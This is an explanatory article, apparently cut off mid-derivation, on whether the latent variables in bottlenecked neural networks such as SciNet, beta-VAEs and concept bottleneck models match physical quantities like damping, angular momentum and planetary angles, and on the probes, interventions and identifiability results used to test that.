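# Neural network bottlenecks that force the use of recoverable physical variables

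## What it means for a network to use a physical variable

A bottleneck is a part of a neural network that the designer keeps small or simple, and that all information affecting the output must pass through. Researchers have trained networks with bottlenecks on pendulums, planets, dusty plasmas and molecules. In several of these experiments, the numbers in the bottleneck matched known physical quantities, such as a damping factor, a force, an energy or an electric charge. The form of the bottleneck varies. In SciNet, which physicists at ETH Zürich built, it is a short list of numbers. In graph networks, it is a sum with one term for each pair of objects. In Hamiltonian networks, it is a single energy-like number whose derivatives give the motion.

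The significance of such a match depends on the claim it is meant to support. The claim that a network uses the energy to make its predictions is stronger than the claim that it encodes the energy somewhere, and it needs different evidence.

### Networks, activity and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The last layer's outputs are the prediction. The numbers computed along the way are the network's internal activity, an often long list that changes with each input while the weights stay fixed.

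The weights start at random values. Training runs the network on examples with known answers and measures the prediction error, commonly the squared difference between the output and the right answer. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average error. In the plain version of this procedure, the error depends only on the output, so nothing specifies what the numbers computed between input and output should represent. Researchers have to check after training whether one of them represents a speed or a mass.

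### Decodable and used

Suppose a network is trained to predict the height of a ball dropped in a vacuum, given its starting height, its mass and the time since its release. The correct answer is the starting height minus ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so it doesn't depend on the mass. But the first layer's random initial weights mix the mass into its activations, and training does little to remove it as long as it doesn't affect the output. The mass can therefore probably be recovered from the network's activations.

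The usual way to look is a linear probe, a linear regression from a network's internal activity to a quantity of interest. The researcher runs the network on many balls of known mass, records the activity, fits a weighted sum of the recorded numbers to the mass, and checks the fit on balls held back from the fitting. The score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the fit explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

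A perfect fit scores 1, and guessing the average mass every time scores 0. A quantity is *decodable* if a second, simple model such as this one, called a probe, can predict it from the activity. Researchers keep the probe simple because a flexible enough probe can compute the quantity itself, so a high score may reflect the probe's computation rather than the network's.

A network *uses* a quantity if changing the quantity's internal representation changes the output as physics predicts. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they edit the network's internal activity and observe how the output responds. For the ball, a researcher would replace the part of the activity that the probe reads as mass with the value from a heavier ball, then run the remaining layers. If the predicted height doesn't change, the mass was decodable, but the test found no evidence that the network used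 it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that adds three whole numbers. Its first internal cell holds the sum of the first two numbers, its second holds the sum of all three, and its third holds the third number. The output copies the second cell and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the input 1, 2, 3, the cells hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first cell recovers 1 + 2 without error. However, if that cell's 3 is replaced with 9, the value it would hold for the input 4, 5, 6, the output is still 6. In a network that added the first two numbers and then added the third to their sum, the same swap would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. Both networks add correctly on every input, and a probe recovers the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from each, so only the swap, which the paper calls an interchange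 intervention, distinguishes them.

Trained networks show the same gap. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state from its present angle and velocity. A linear probe read the pendulum's energy from the network's activity with R² = 1.00. But when they overwrote the energy reading with that of another state, the change in output was uncorrelated with the change in energy (−0.01). They then trained a new readout on the same frozen activity to predict the swing's turning point, which the energy determines, and the correlation was 0.97. One would expect a readout trained for that purpose to use the energy, so the first result is more informative. The explanation for it is that angle and velocity already determine the next state, so the energy adds nothing.

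A network can also use a variable that a probe can read only weakly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) documents this mismatch and its reverse in networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, swapping the activity at an object's location changed the answer, although a probe could read the count there only weakly. In the final layer, a probe read the count accurately at those locations, but swapping the activity there had no effect.

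*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, points out that interventions can also mislead. An unchanged output does not prove that the network ignores a quantity, since the network may have used a second copy elsewhere in its activity. A changed output may come from damage to other information that the edited numbers also carried. Both possibilities are hard to rule out in a large network with many parallel routes.

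### The bottleneck argument

A bottleneck removes the parallel routes from the observations *x* to the output. The network first computes a short list of numbers *z*(*x*) from the observations. Each entry is a latent variable, or latent, which is a number the network computes internally and did not receive as a label. A second part of the network, the decoder *D*, then produces the output from *z* alone, or from *z* and a question *q* such as "where will the ball be after two seconds?". The output is *D*(*z*(*x*), *q*), so *x* can affect it only through *z*. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020) uses this form for SciNet, which is modelled on a physicist who condenses measurements into a few parameters and then answers questions using only those parameters.

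If two sets of observations give the same *z*, the network gives them the same output for every question. So when the right answers to a question differ, *z* must differ too, or the network gets at least one answer wrong. For a fixed question, a constant *z* also means a constant output, which cannot score above R² = 0. Any network of this form that scores higher must therefore respond to changes in *z*. Its architecture and accuracy are enough to show that it uses *z* as a whole, without a probe or an intervention.

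In the ball example, if the network must compress height and mass into one latent before it receives the time, it can predict accurately only if that latent carries the height, which leaves no room for the mass. With two latents, the second may carry the mass even though the network doesn't use it. The argument therefore applies to the list of latents as a whole, not to each latent in it.

The width of the bottleneck can therefore be informative. Iten and colleagues prove that if the answers depend on *n* independent degrees of freedom in the observations, a network of this kind needs at least *n* latents. The proof assumes that the decoder is smooth, meaning that its output has no jumps or kinks as the latents vary. Without that condition, a single latent would always be enough, because one real number has infinitely many digits and could store several others by interleaving their digits.

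The argument does not determine what *z* consists of. A bottleneck passes the information the task requires, which need not be the quantity a physicist would have picked. Liao and Cao also forced next-state prediction through two numbers and found that those numbers encoded the state. A linear probe for the energy scored an R² of about 0.003, though a probe that could square and add would have done better, since energy is a function of the state.

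Three questions follow, and they apply to every case below:

1. Must the output pass through this place?
2. Is what passes the physical quantity, and up to which transformations?
3. Can a person read it out?

The network's design answers the first. The other two take an experiment, and an example with numbers shows why.

### Motion at constant speed

A particle that starts at *x*₀ and moves along a line at constant speed *v* has position *x*₀ + *vt* at time *t*. A network receives part of the particle's trajectory, compresses it into two latents, and has to give the position at some later time. Iten and colleagues use this case to introduce their design, with *x*₀ and *v* as the natural choice of latents. A second network could instead use the latents *a* = *x*₀ + *v* and *b* = *x*₀ − *v*. For a particle that starts at 2 metres and moves at 3 metres per second, *a* is 5 and *b* is −1.

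| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | *x*₀ and *v* | *a* = *x*₀ + *v* and *b* = *x*₀ − *v* |
| Their values | 2 and 3 | 5 and −1 |
| Decoder | *x*₀ + *vt* | (*a* + *b*)/2 + (*a* − *b*)*t*/2 |
| Prediction for *t* = 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Prediction after adding 1 to the first latent | 15 | 16.5 |

The two networks make the same predictions for every particle at every time, so prediction error cannot be used to choose between them. The second pair of latents also has a physical meaning, since *a* is the particle's position at one second and *b* is its position one second before the start. This pair is an equivalent representation, meaning a different internal variable that yields the same predictions. Intervening on a single latent does distinguish the networks, as the last row shows, because adding 1 to *a* raises the starting position and the speed by half a unit each.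 Raising only the speed by 1 in the second network requires adding 1 to *a* and subtracting 1 from *b*. The prediction for *t* = 4 then becomes 18, just as when *v* goes from 3 to 4 in the first network.

Any invertible change of the latents works as well as sums and differences, provided the decoder starts by undoing it. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) shows this for a linear autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input through a bottleneck using only weighted sums. If the encoder is a matrix *B* and the decoder a matrix *A*, then *AB* = (*AC*)(*C*⁻¹*B*) for every invertible matrix *C*, so any such change of coordinates in the latents leaves the output the same. *Properties from Mechanisms* (2021) extends the point to nonlinear autoencoders, where reproducing the input determines the encoder only up to an invertible function.

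This is why anyone claiming recovery has to specify which transformations are allowed. The strictest useful claim allows only reordering, rescaling and shifting, so one latent could be the speed in unfamiliar units and another the starting position measured from an unfamiliar origin. A looser claim also allows linear mixing, as with *a* and *b*. A linear probe on both latents still recovers the speed with R² = 1, but a probe on *a* alone reaches only 0.5 if *x*₀ and *v* are independent and have equal variance. The loosest claim allows any invertible map, in which case a linear probe can fail even though the latents contain all the information.

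Linear mixing occurs in practice. In *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino (2026) trained an autoencoder with two latents on 55 calculated pressure profiles of thin airfoils that differed only in their curvature and their angle to the wind. Four trainings from different random starts produced four different coordinate systems, but in each of them a linear fit from the two latents recovered both the angle and the curvature with an R² of almost 1. The individual latents varied between trainings even though the data were noise-free and came from a linear theory, which makes this a very easy case.

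Requiring the latents to vary independently of each other, as *x*₀ and *v* do when the experimenter picks them separately, is not enough to rule out the mixtures. If *x*₀ and *v* are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then *x*₀ + *v* and *x*₀ − *v* are independent too. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved more generally that any set of two or more independent continuous factors has infinitely many thorough mixtures with exactly the same distribution, which cannot be distinguished from the originals by observations alone. Ruling them out requires something more, from either the design of the network or the data.

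In *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning*, Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues (2026) use recordings from several environments in which the same quantities govern the system but take different typical values. They prove that *r* + 2 environments are enough to identify *r* quantities up to reordering, rescaling and shifting, if the environments differ enough in each quantity's typical value and spread. In a trained network, the match between the latents and the true quantities was good but well short of exact. On a damped oscillator with an unknown spring constant and damping coefficient, their mean correlation was about 0.90 on data from the chosen environments and 0.71 on the general mix of oscillators.

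### Reading the quantity out

A quantity is *recoverable* if a person can read it out of the network, exactly or up to a stated transformation. This is mostly routine for someone who already has a hypothesis. A physicist who suspects that the second network uses starting position and speed fits a linear map from (*a*, *b*) to (*x*₀, *v*) and finds R² = 1, so the fitted coefficients give the conversion. Someone without a hypothesis has only two columns of numbers, but can count the latents, or change one and watch the predicted track start higher and climb more steeply. They can also use symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits given inputs and outputs. These methods are feasible because there are few latents, whereas there may be many thousands of weights.

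A general-purpose network has no such bottleneck to inspect, and its design does not even show what the output must pass through. Probes cannot supply this information. Writing about transformers, the general-purpose sequence networks behind chatbots, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that when several descriptions of a system's state can all be decoded, a standard probe cannot tell which of them the network uses.

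## Autoencoder latents that match physical parameters

SciNet, which Iten and colleagues first released in 2018 and revised in 2020, is structured like an autoencoder but outputs the answer to a question about its input instead of reproducing the input. The latents therefore need to contain only the information needed to answer the questions.

### From observation to answer

For a damped pendulum, one pass through the network has these steps:

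1. The *observation* is a list of 50 positions of the pendulum, at equal intervals over five seconds.
2. The *encoder*, with inner layers of 500 and 100 neurons, computes three *latents* from the 50 positions.
3. The *question* is a single number, a time between 0 and 10 seconds. It enters after the latents, so the latents cannot depend on it, and the same three numbers have to serve for every time.
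4. The *decoder*, with two inner layers of 100 neurons, receives the latents and the time.
5. The decoder's output is the *answer*, the predicted position at that time.

Iten and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together on 95,000 simulated examples, each with an observation, a question and the correct answer. The examples did not contain the pendulum's physical parameters.

The encoder does not output the latents directly. For latent *i* it outputs a mean *μᵢ* and a spread *σᵢ*, and the decoder receives *μᵢ* + *σᵢεᵢ*, where *εᵢ* is a fresh random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An autoencoder with this kind of noise is a variational autoencoder. Training minimizes the β-VAE loss:

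*C* = ‖*â* − *a*‖² + (*β*/2) Σᵢ (*μᵢ*² + *σᵢ*² − log *σᵢ*²) + constant.

Here *a* is the correct answer, *â* is the network's answer, and *β* is a number of zero or more that the researcher chooses.

The squared error is lower when the answers are more accurate, while the sum over latents penalizes information. For each latent, the penalty is lowest at *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1, and a latent with those values for every observation is pure noise that gives the decoder no information. A latent carries information only if its mean varies noticeably compared with its spread. Means far from zero raise *μ*², and a small spread raises −log *σ*². A spread of 0.1, for example, adds about 1.8*β* to the loss. Training therefore tends to reduce a latent to noise unless its information lowers the squared error by more than it raises the penalty.

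The penalty discourages the use of a latent only when noise is added to it. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (Li, Gu and Wu, 2024) extended SciNet with latents that follow a learned differential equation. Li and colleagues found that the noise made training unstable, so they set *ε* to zero but kept the penalty. Without noise, the decoder receives *μ* exactly, so a network can avoid nearly all of the penalty by shrinking a latent a thousandfold and scaling it back up in the decoder. They chose the number of latents separately, by training networks of several sizes and taking the smallest whose loss was not much higher than the rest.

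The penalty also favours latents that vary independently. Iten and colleagues show that, up to a constant, the penalty's average over the observations is an upper bound on a measure of dependence that is zero only for independent latents. This bound applies to the noisy latents, but researchers usually inspect the means. When Locatello and colleagues compared β-VAE with similar methods, stronger penalties generally made the noisy latents less correlated but the means more correlated.

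### The pendulum, the collision and the qubits

In the pendulum simulations, the mass was 1 kg and every swing started 1 metre from rest position. Only the spring constant *κ* (5 to 10 kg/s²) and the damping factor *b* (0.5 to 1 kg/s) varied. The position at time *t* is

*x*(*t*) = e^(−*bt*/2) cos(*ωt*), with *ω* = √(*κ* − *b*²/4).

The network's root mean square error was below 2% of the starting amplitude, or 2 centimetres. Because the swing dies down, it is fairer to compare the error with the typical displacement over the ten seconds, which is about 26 centimetres if the question times are evenly spread. That still gives an R² of about 0.99. One latent varied almost linearly with *b* and hardly at all with *κ*, while another varied almost linearly with *κ* and not with *b*. The third stayed nearly constant, so it was effectively unused.

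Iten and colleagues call the latent that tracks *κ* the frequency in their main text and the spring constant in their appendix. It is hard to tell from the data which it stores. Doubling *b* from 0.5 to 1 changes the frequency *ω* by at most 2%, and √*κ* is nearly linear in *κ* between 5 and 10. A latent that stored the exact frequency would therefore also look nearly linear in *κ* and nearly independent of *b*. Simulations with much stronger damping would distinguish the two.

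The collision experiment involves two particles of 1 kg each. One circles the origin on a rod 1 metre long, and the other flies in freely and hits it. The observation consists of five timed positions of each particle before the collision, with about 1 centimetre of noise. The question contains five timed positions of the free particle *after* the collision and a later time. The answer is the rotating particle's position at that time. A physicist would use the total angular momentum, which the collision conserves. In these units it is

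*J* = *ω* − *v* = *ω*′ − *v*′,

where *ω* is the rotating particle's angular velocity, *v* is the free particle's velocity along the *x*-axis, and primes mark values after the collision. The question reveals *v*′, so the decoder needs only *J* from the observation to work out *ω*′.

The network had one latent, and its error was below 4% of the rod's length. A plot showed that the latent tracked *J*. But an accurate network with a single latent could hardly have stored anything else, because different values of *J* require different answers, so the latent has to determine *J*. The latent also has almost no room to vary among observations with the same *J*. If it varied for every value of *J*, each value would need its own interval on the number line, and the line cannot hold that many separate intervals.

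The experiment showed that training could reach a low error, which was not guaranteed. It gives less support to Iten and colleagues' suggestion that conservation laws emerge naturally from compression, because they set the amount of compression by hand. They also set *β* to zero, which removed the penalty on information. With two latents, a network could have stored *ω* and *v* separately and answered just as well.

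The quantum experiment varied the number of latents. A qubit is a quantum system with two basic states, such as an electron whose spin points up or down. Two complex numbers, or four real ones, describe its general state. The squared magnitudes must add up to 1, and rotating both complex numbers by a common phase changes nothing measurable, so two real parameters remain. Two qubits take four complex numbers, or eight real ones, and the same two conditions leave six.

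The observation lists the probability of a certain outcome in each of 10 fixed measurements, or 30 for two qubits. The question describes another measurement, and the answer is the probability of its outcome. Iten and colleagues trained networks with zero to five latents for one qubit and zero to nine for two qubits, ran each three times, and kept the best run. The error fell until the network had two latents for one qubit and six for two qubits. When they restricted the fixed measurements to ones that could not determine the whole state, the error stayed high however many latents they allowed, because the latents cannot contain information that is missing from the observation.

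### The number of latents and their meaning

These counts fit Iten and colleagues' theorem that *n* degrees of freedom require at least *n* latents. The proof assumes an *n*-dimensional set of observations and a fixed list of questions whose correct answers together identify each observation. The answers must vary smoothly with the observation, and the observation must vary smoothly with the answers. For the particle at constant speed, "where is it at time 0?" and "where is it at time 1?" are enough. The answers are *x*₀ and *x*₀ + *v*, and the pair covers an area of the plane as the starting position and speed vary.

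Now suppose a network answers every question correctly with *m* latents, where *m* is less than *n*. For the fixed list of questions, the decoder maps *m* numbers to a list of answers, and its outputs must include the whole *n*-dimensional set of correct answers. A smooth decoder cannot do this because, by Sard's theorem, the outputs of a smooth function of *m* variables have zero volume in a space of more than *m* dimensions. For example, if *n* is 2 and *m* is 1, the decoder's pairs of answers lie on a smooth curve, which has no area and so misses almost all the correct pairs.

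Continuity alone would not be enough, because some continuous curves pass through every point of a square. Smoothness rules out these curves because they have corners at every scale. The theorem also covers only exact answers, and trained networks are never exact. A smooth curve can zigzag through a square so tightly that it comes within a millimetre of every point, and a network with too few latents could in principle imitate it. Its decoder's output would have to change sharply with tiny changes in the latent. Such a function is hard to train, and any noise in the latent would ruin its output. Researchers can therefore usually identify *n* as the number of latents at which the error stops falling.

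The theorem doesn't determine what each latent represents, because a decoder can undo any smooth, invertible transformation of the latents. The two latents could be spring constant and damping, frequency and decay rate, or two mixtures of these. The number of latents also depends on what varies in the data set, not just on the equation of motion. If Iten and colleagues had also varied the pendulum's starting amplitude and phase, the theorem would have required four latents for the same equation.

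*Achieving Occam's Razor* (Antal, Chesebro and colleagues, 2023) uses this count to find redundant parameters in scientific models. Its method, FixFit, trains a network with a bottleneck to predict a simulation's output from its parameters. If two parameters affect the output only through their product, one latent can replace both.

They tested it on the orbit of one body around another, with four parameters: the orbiting body's mass *m*₁, the central body's mass *m*₂, the closest distance *r*₀, and the angular velocity *ω*₀ at that point. The path depends on only two numbers, the eccentricity *e* (its shape) and the semi-latus rectum *l* (its size):

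*e* = |*r*₀³*ω*₀²/(*Gm*₂) − 1| and *l* = *r*₀⁴*ω*₀²/(*Gm*₂),

where *G* is the gravitational constant. They trained ten networks at each bottleneck width on 2,276 simulated orbits. The error stopped falling at two latents, and *m*₁ had no influence on either, as the formulas imply. But the latents were not *e* and *l*. One depended on *r*₀ alone, and the other on *r*₀, *m*₂ and *ω*₀ together. That pair carries the same information, because *l* = *r*₀(1 + *e*) when *r*₀ is the closest distance.

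When Antal and colleagues fitted the four original parameters to an orbit, they found a wide range of equally good solutions, but fitting the two latents gave only one. The orbit depends on *m*₂ and *ω*₀ only through *ω*₀²/*m*₂, so no network could determine the two separately from it. The method also worked on a simulation of activity in 78 brain regions, where the answer was not known in advance. Four latents replaced 11 parameters, three of which had no detectable influence. Antal and colleagues point out that such latents are not unique and suggest favoring latents that depend on few parameters.

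Some quantities with *n* degrees of freedom need more than *n* latents. An angle has one degree of freedom, but a single latent that runs from 0 to 360 puts 359° and 1° at opposite ends, although they are only 2° apart. Because the encoder is continuous, it can only approximate this jump with a very steep slope, and observations near the jump get large errors. Two latents, such as the sine and cosine of the angle, avoid the problem.

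The same problem arises for a qubit, whose states form a sphere. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every continuous map from a sphere to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same point. Opposite points on this sphere are states that the right measurement distinguishes with certainty. An encoder with two latents therefore gives at least one such pair the same latent values. For the measurement that separates them, the correct probabilities are 1 and 0, but the network predicts the same probability for both, so it is off by at least one half on one of them. Iten and colleagues saw a small further drop in error from two latents to three and attribute it to this obstacle. They add that the obstacle makes the latents hard to interpret, so the qubit experiment is evidence for how many latents are needed but provides little evidence about what each one holds.

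### Why independence is not enough

The pendulum network separated *κ* from *b*, although the theorem on the number of latents would have allowed any mixture of the two. It did so partly because Iten and colleagues sampled *κ* and *b* independently, and the penalty favours independent latents. If stiffer springs also had more friction, *κ* and *b* would vary together, and a penalty on dependence would push the latents away from these parameters. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that they assume independence and leave correlated data to future work.

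Independent sampling does not fully solve the problem. Independent component analysis is the study of how to recover independent signals from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from several microphones. If the mixtures are weighted sums and at most one signal follows a bell curve, independence is enough to identify the signals up to order and scale. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that it is not enough for nonlinear mixtures. Locatello and colleagues' proof shows how to construct a false set of independent factors. The table applies this construction to a pendulum with *κ* = 8.75 and *b* = 0.75, assuming that both parameters are spread evenly over their ranges.

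| Step | From *κ* | From *b* |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 8.75 | 0.75 |
| Fraction of the range below it | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Point on a bell curve with that fraction below it | 0.674 | 0 |
| Both numbers rotated together by 45° | 0.477 | 0.477 |
| Fraction of the bell curve below each | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Same fraction of the original range | 8.42 | 0.84 |

The rotation mixes the parameters. Two independent, normally distributed numbers with equal spread form a round cloud of points whose distribution is unchanged by rotation, so the new numbers are independent too. The last two steps return them to the original ranges. Over all pendulums, the false parameters have exactly the same distribution as the true ones, but each depends on both *κ* and *b*. A decoder can undo the steps, so neither the trajectories nor the statistics of the latents reveal the substitution.

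One possible reason SciNet's latents lined up with *κ* and *b* is that rotated latents would not have been independent. Evenly spread values of *κ* and *b* fill a rectangle, and when that rectangle is tilted, knowing one coordinate narrows down the other. The false parameters in the table remain independent only because they are nonlinear functions of *κ* and *b*. Training may favour functions closer to linear, but the loss does not guarantee this.

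Locatello and colleagues tested such tendencies and found them unreliable. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random starts for each combination. They then scored how well the latents separated the true factors, such as an object's shape or position. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to pick the good runs without knowing the true factors. A physicist trying to discover unknown parameters would therefore have several trained networks with different latents and no list of parameters to compare them with.

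*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the theorem concerns arbitrary data sets. Real data may have structure that favours the true factors, and a suitable method may exploit it. Researchers then have to identify that structure, which takes several forms in physics.

### Equations, environments and related tasks

The most powerful addition is a decoder that solves a differential equation of known form, leaving only the parameters to find. Yao, Muller and Locatello (2024) consider such a network in *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science*. If different parameters always produce different trajectories, fitting the data recovers their exact values. They confirmed this on 63 standard systems and a pole balanced on a cart. The condition fails for d*x*/d*t* = *abx*, where the data determine only the product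 *ab*.

Yao and colleagues conclude from Locatello's theorem that the parameters are in general not identifiable when the equation's form is unknown. Pairs of recordings that share some parameters can help if the encoder has to give both recordings the same values in a chosen block of latents, while all the latents together still have to reproduce each recording. This recovers the shared parameters as a block, up to an invertible map that may mix them.

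Yao and colleagues tested this on a simulation of global winds whose settings included the thickness of an atmospheric layer. A classifier identified the thickness almost perfectly from the block of four latents reserved for the shared settings, but was right only about half the time when given either of the other two blocks. With two baseline networks, its accuracy was about 60% on every block. They also used real sea-surface temperatures, pairing locations at similar latitudes, and the shared latents predicted the climate zone with 90% accuracy. This is weaker evidence of recovery, because nobody knows the true parameters for the real data and whether a place is tropical could be predicted from many different latents.

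Recordings from several environments can give a tighter match. Many earlier methods with guarantees of this kind need labels identifying each recording's environment. *Meta-iLaD* (Ye, Piya and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a few other recordings from the same environment. The encoder estimates the parameters from them, and the network uses the estimate to predict a new recording. The paper's theorem guarantees that the latents match the *d* parameters up to order, scale and shift, if there are at least 2*d* + 1 sufficiently different environments and some further conditions hold. In tests on simulated image sequences, the mean correlation between latents and true parameters was 0.98 for a pendulum and 0.99 for a cart with a pole. The correlation was barely lower for parameters outside the training range.

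An older method, which estimates the parameters from the same recording it has to reproduce, reached only 0.24 on the pendulum. This comparison overstates the importance of the companion recordings. When Ye and colleagues made their own network estimate the parameters this way and changed nothing else, the correlation in prediction fell from 0.98 to 0.91. Removing the penalty on dependence between latents lowered it to 0.88. The theorem explains why a match is possible, but the quality of the match also depended on ordinary training choices.

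Linear structure offers another route. Blanke and Lelarge (2023), in *Interpretable Meta-Learning of Physical Systems*, study related tasks, such as measuring the electric potential around three charges at fixed places, with different charges in each task. Their network, CAMEL, predicts

*c*(*x*) + *w*₁*v*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ᵣ*v*ᵣ(*x*)

at position *x*. All tasks share the functions *c* and *v*, and each task has its own short list of weights *w*. Everything particular to a task passes through those weights. The true potential has the same form, with the charges in place of the weights, because each charge contributes in proportion to its size.

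The measurements form a table with one row per task and one column per position. Physically, this table is a product of charges and position-dependent factors, and the network models it as a product of weights and learned functions. If the tasks and positions vary enough and the fit is exact, the charges must be a linear function of the weights. Blanke and Lelarge trained the network without charge labels, but needed the known charges of the training tasks to estimate this linear function. With ten such tasks, they estimated the charges of new set-ups with an error below 1%.

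Where parameters enter nonlinearly, this holds only for small changes. In a capacitor with a misaligned plate, CAMEL identified the misalignment well when it was slight. *Amortized Neural-Symbolic Inverse Dynamics* (Rufolo, Piga and Forgione, 2026) addresses the nonlinear case by training a second network to convert CAMEL's weights into physical parameters. On a simulated robot arm with two joints, this approach was competitive with classical methods in accuracy and about 1,000 times faster. The match is looser because the conversion is flexible. The result indicates that the weights determine the parameters, but not how much processing the second network does to recover them.

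### Leakage

A latent can closely match one parameter and still encode another. Suppose a pendulum network has the latents *z*₁ = *b* + *κ*/100 and *z*₂ = *b*, where *b* is the damping and *κ* is the spring constant. The decoder can recover *κ* exactly, because *z*₁ − *z*₂ = *κ*/100. But if *κ* and *b* are spread evenly over their ranges, *b* explains 99% of the variance of *z*₁, so someone who plotted both latents against the parameters would conclude that each encodes only the damping.

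Researchers call this leakage, and they have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models. In these networks each latent has a name, and the designers train it on labels for the concept it is named after. A second network then predicts the target from the concepts alone. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the leakage as

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

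where *H* is the uncertainty about the target *y*, *c* is the concept as a plain yes or no, and *ĉ* is the network's continuous value for it. The formula gives the extra information about the target that someone gains from the continuous value after learning the yes or no.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested concepts that should have been useless for the task. They removed all fours and fives from a collection of handwritten digits, keeping equal numbers of odd and even ones, and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The correct label for both concepts was "no" for every image. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept probabilities. The second network scored 69%, although it should have scored 50%.

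The probabilities were informative because they varied from image to image even when the answer was always "no". An image that somewhat resembles a four gets a higher value than one that doesn't. The "four" latent therefore correlated (−0.72) with the main direction in which the images differ, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The concept network was not trained on the odd-or-even task, so the leak did not come from optimizing for it.

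A bottleneck that is too narrow for its task makes leakage worse. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues had a network predict whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but gave it latents for only two of them. The score was how often a random positive case ranked above a random negative one. A network given the true labels of the two concepts scored 0.875. The bottleneck network, trained on the concepts and the task together, scored 0.999, and each of its two latents contained some information about the missing third concept.

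Accurate concept predictions therefore do not guarantee an effective bottleneck, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also notes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests the bottleneck more directly by retraining the model with the concept labels shuffled among the images. If the predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should drop to chance. One model passed this and a related test, while another leaked a lot of information through its continuous concept values.

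SciNet has no concept labels to shuffle. When *β* is above zero, the noise in its latents offers some protection by drowning out small variations such as the *κ*/100 in the example. The collision network had *β* = 0, so it had no penalty for shrinking the noise. Iten and colleagues support their matches for the pendulum and the collision with plots of latents against known quantities, which can miss a small leak. An intervention would be a stricter test. For the pendulum, a researcher would change only the latent that tracks the damping and run the decoder at many times *t*. The predicted swing should die down faster or more slowly, while its frequency stays almost the same.

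## Latents that match the planets' angles around the Sun

Unlike a pendulum's damping, a planet's position changes with time. For quantities like this, Iten and colleagues restricted how SciNet's latents may change over time, and they tested the restriction on the Sun and Mars.

The network receives two angles, the directions of the Sun and of Mars as seen from Earth in one week, measured against the fixed stars. It has to predict both angles for each of the next 20 weeks, and later in training for 50. An encoder turns the starting angles into two latents, and for every week that passes, the network adds a constant to each:

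*r*(*t* + 1) = *r*(*t*) + *b*.

Training sets the two constants in *b*, which are the same for every starting week. A decoder then computes the two angles from that week's latents. The decoder is also the same for every week and doesn't receive the date, so any information specific to that week has to come from the latents.

Iten and colleagues simulated 3,665 weekly observations, enough to cover Copernicus's 70-year life, with Earth and Mars moving at constant speed on circular orbits. The network's root mean square error was below 0.4% of a full turn, or about 1.4°. This error may not show how accurate the network is on new data, because they list 95,000 training sequences and 5,000 test sequences. If both sets came from the same 3,665 weeks, nearly every test sequence was also in the training set.

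Plots of the latents against the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun showed that each latent was a linear combination of the two angles. The training data contained no angles measured from the Sun.

### The geometry

Call the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun *φ*ᴇ and *φ*ᴍ, and the radii of their orbits *R*ᴇ and *R*ᴍ. From Earth, the Sun lies in the opposite direction to Earth as seen from the Sun, so its angle is

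*θ*ₛ = *φ*ᴇ + 180°.

The angle of Mars as seen from Earth, *θ*ᴍ, is the direction of the line from Earth to Mars:

tan *θ*ᴍ = (*R*ᴍ sin *φ*ᴍ − *R*ᴇ sin *φ*ᴇ) / (*R*ᴍ cos *φ*ᴍ − *R*ᴇ cos *φ*ᴇ),

where the signs of the numerator and denominator determine the quadrant. The table follows both planets for 30 weeks, with *R*ᴍ = 1.524 *R*ᴇ. Earth overtakes Mars in week 10.

| Week | Earth from the Sun | Mars from the Sun | Mars from Earth | Change in the last column |
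|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0° | 63.3° | 101.5° | |
| 5 | 65.5° | 81.7° | 107.9° | +6.4° |
| 10 | 100.0° | 100.0° | 100.0° | −7.9° |
| 15 | 134.5° | 118.3° | 92.1° | −7.9° |
| 20 | 169.0° | 136.7° | 98.5° | +6.4° |
| 25 | 203.5° | 155.0° | 114.0° | +15.5° |
| 30 | 238.0° | 173.4° | 133.8° | +19.8° |

Seen from the Sun, Earth advances by 6.90° a week and Mars by 3.67°. From Earth, Mars appears to move backwards for about ten weeks, by up to 2.5° a week when Earth overtakes it, and forwards by up to 4.9° a week when it is on the far side of the Sun. A latent that copies *θ*ᴍ therefore cannot reproduce this motion with a constant update.

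The encoder can avoid the problem by converting the angles once, at the start:

*φ*ᴍ = *θ*ᴍ + arcsin[(*R*ᴇ/*R*ᴍ) sin(*θ*ᴍ − *θ*ₛ)].

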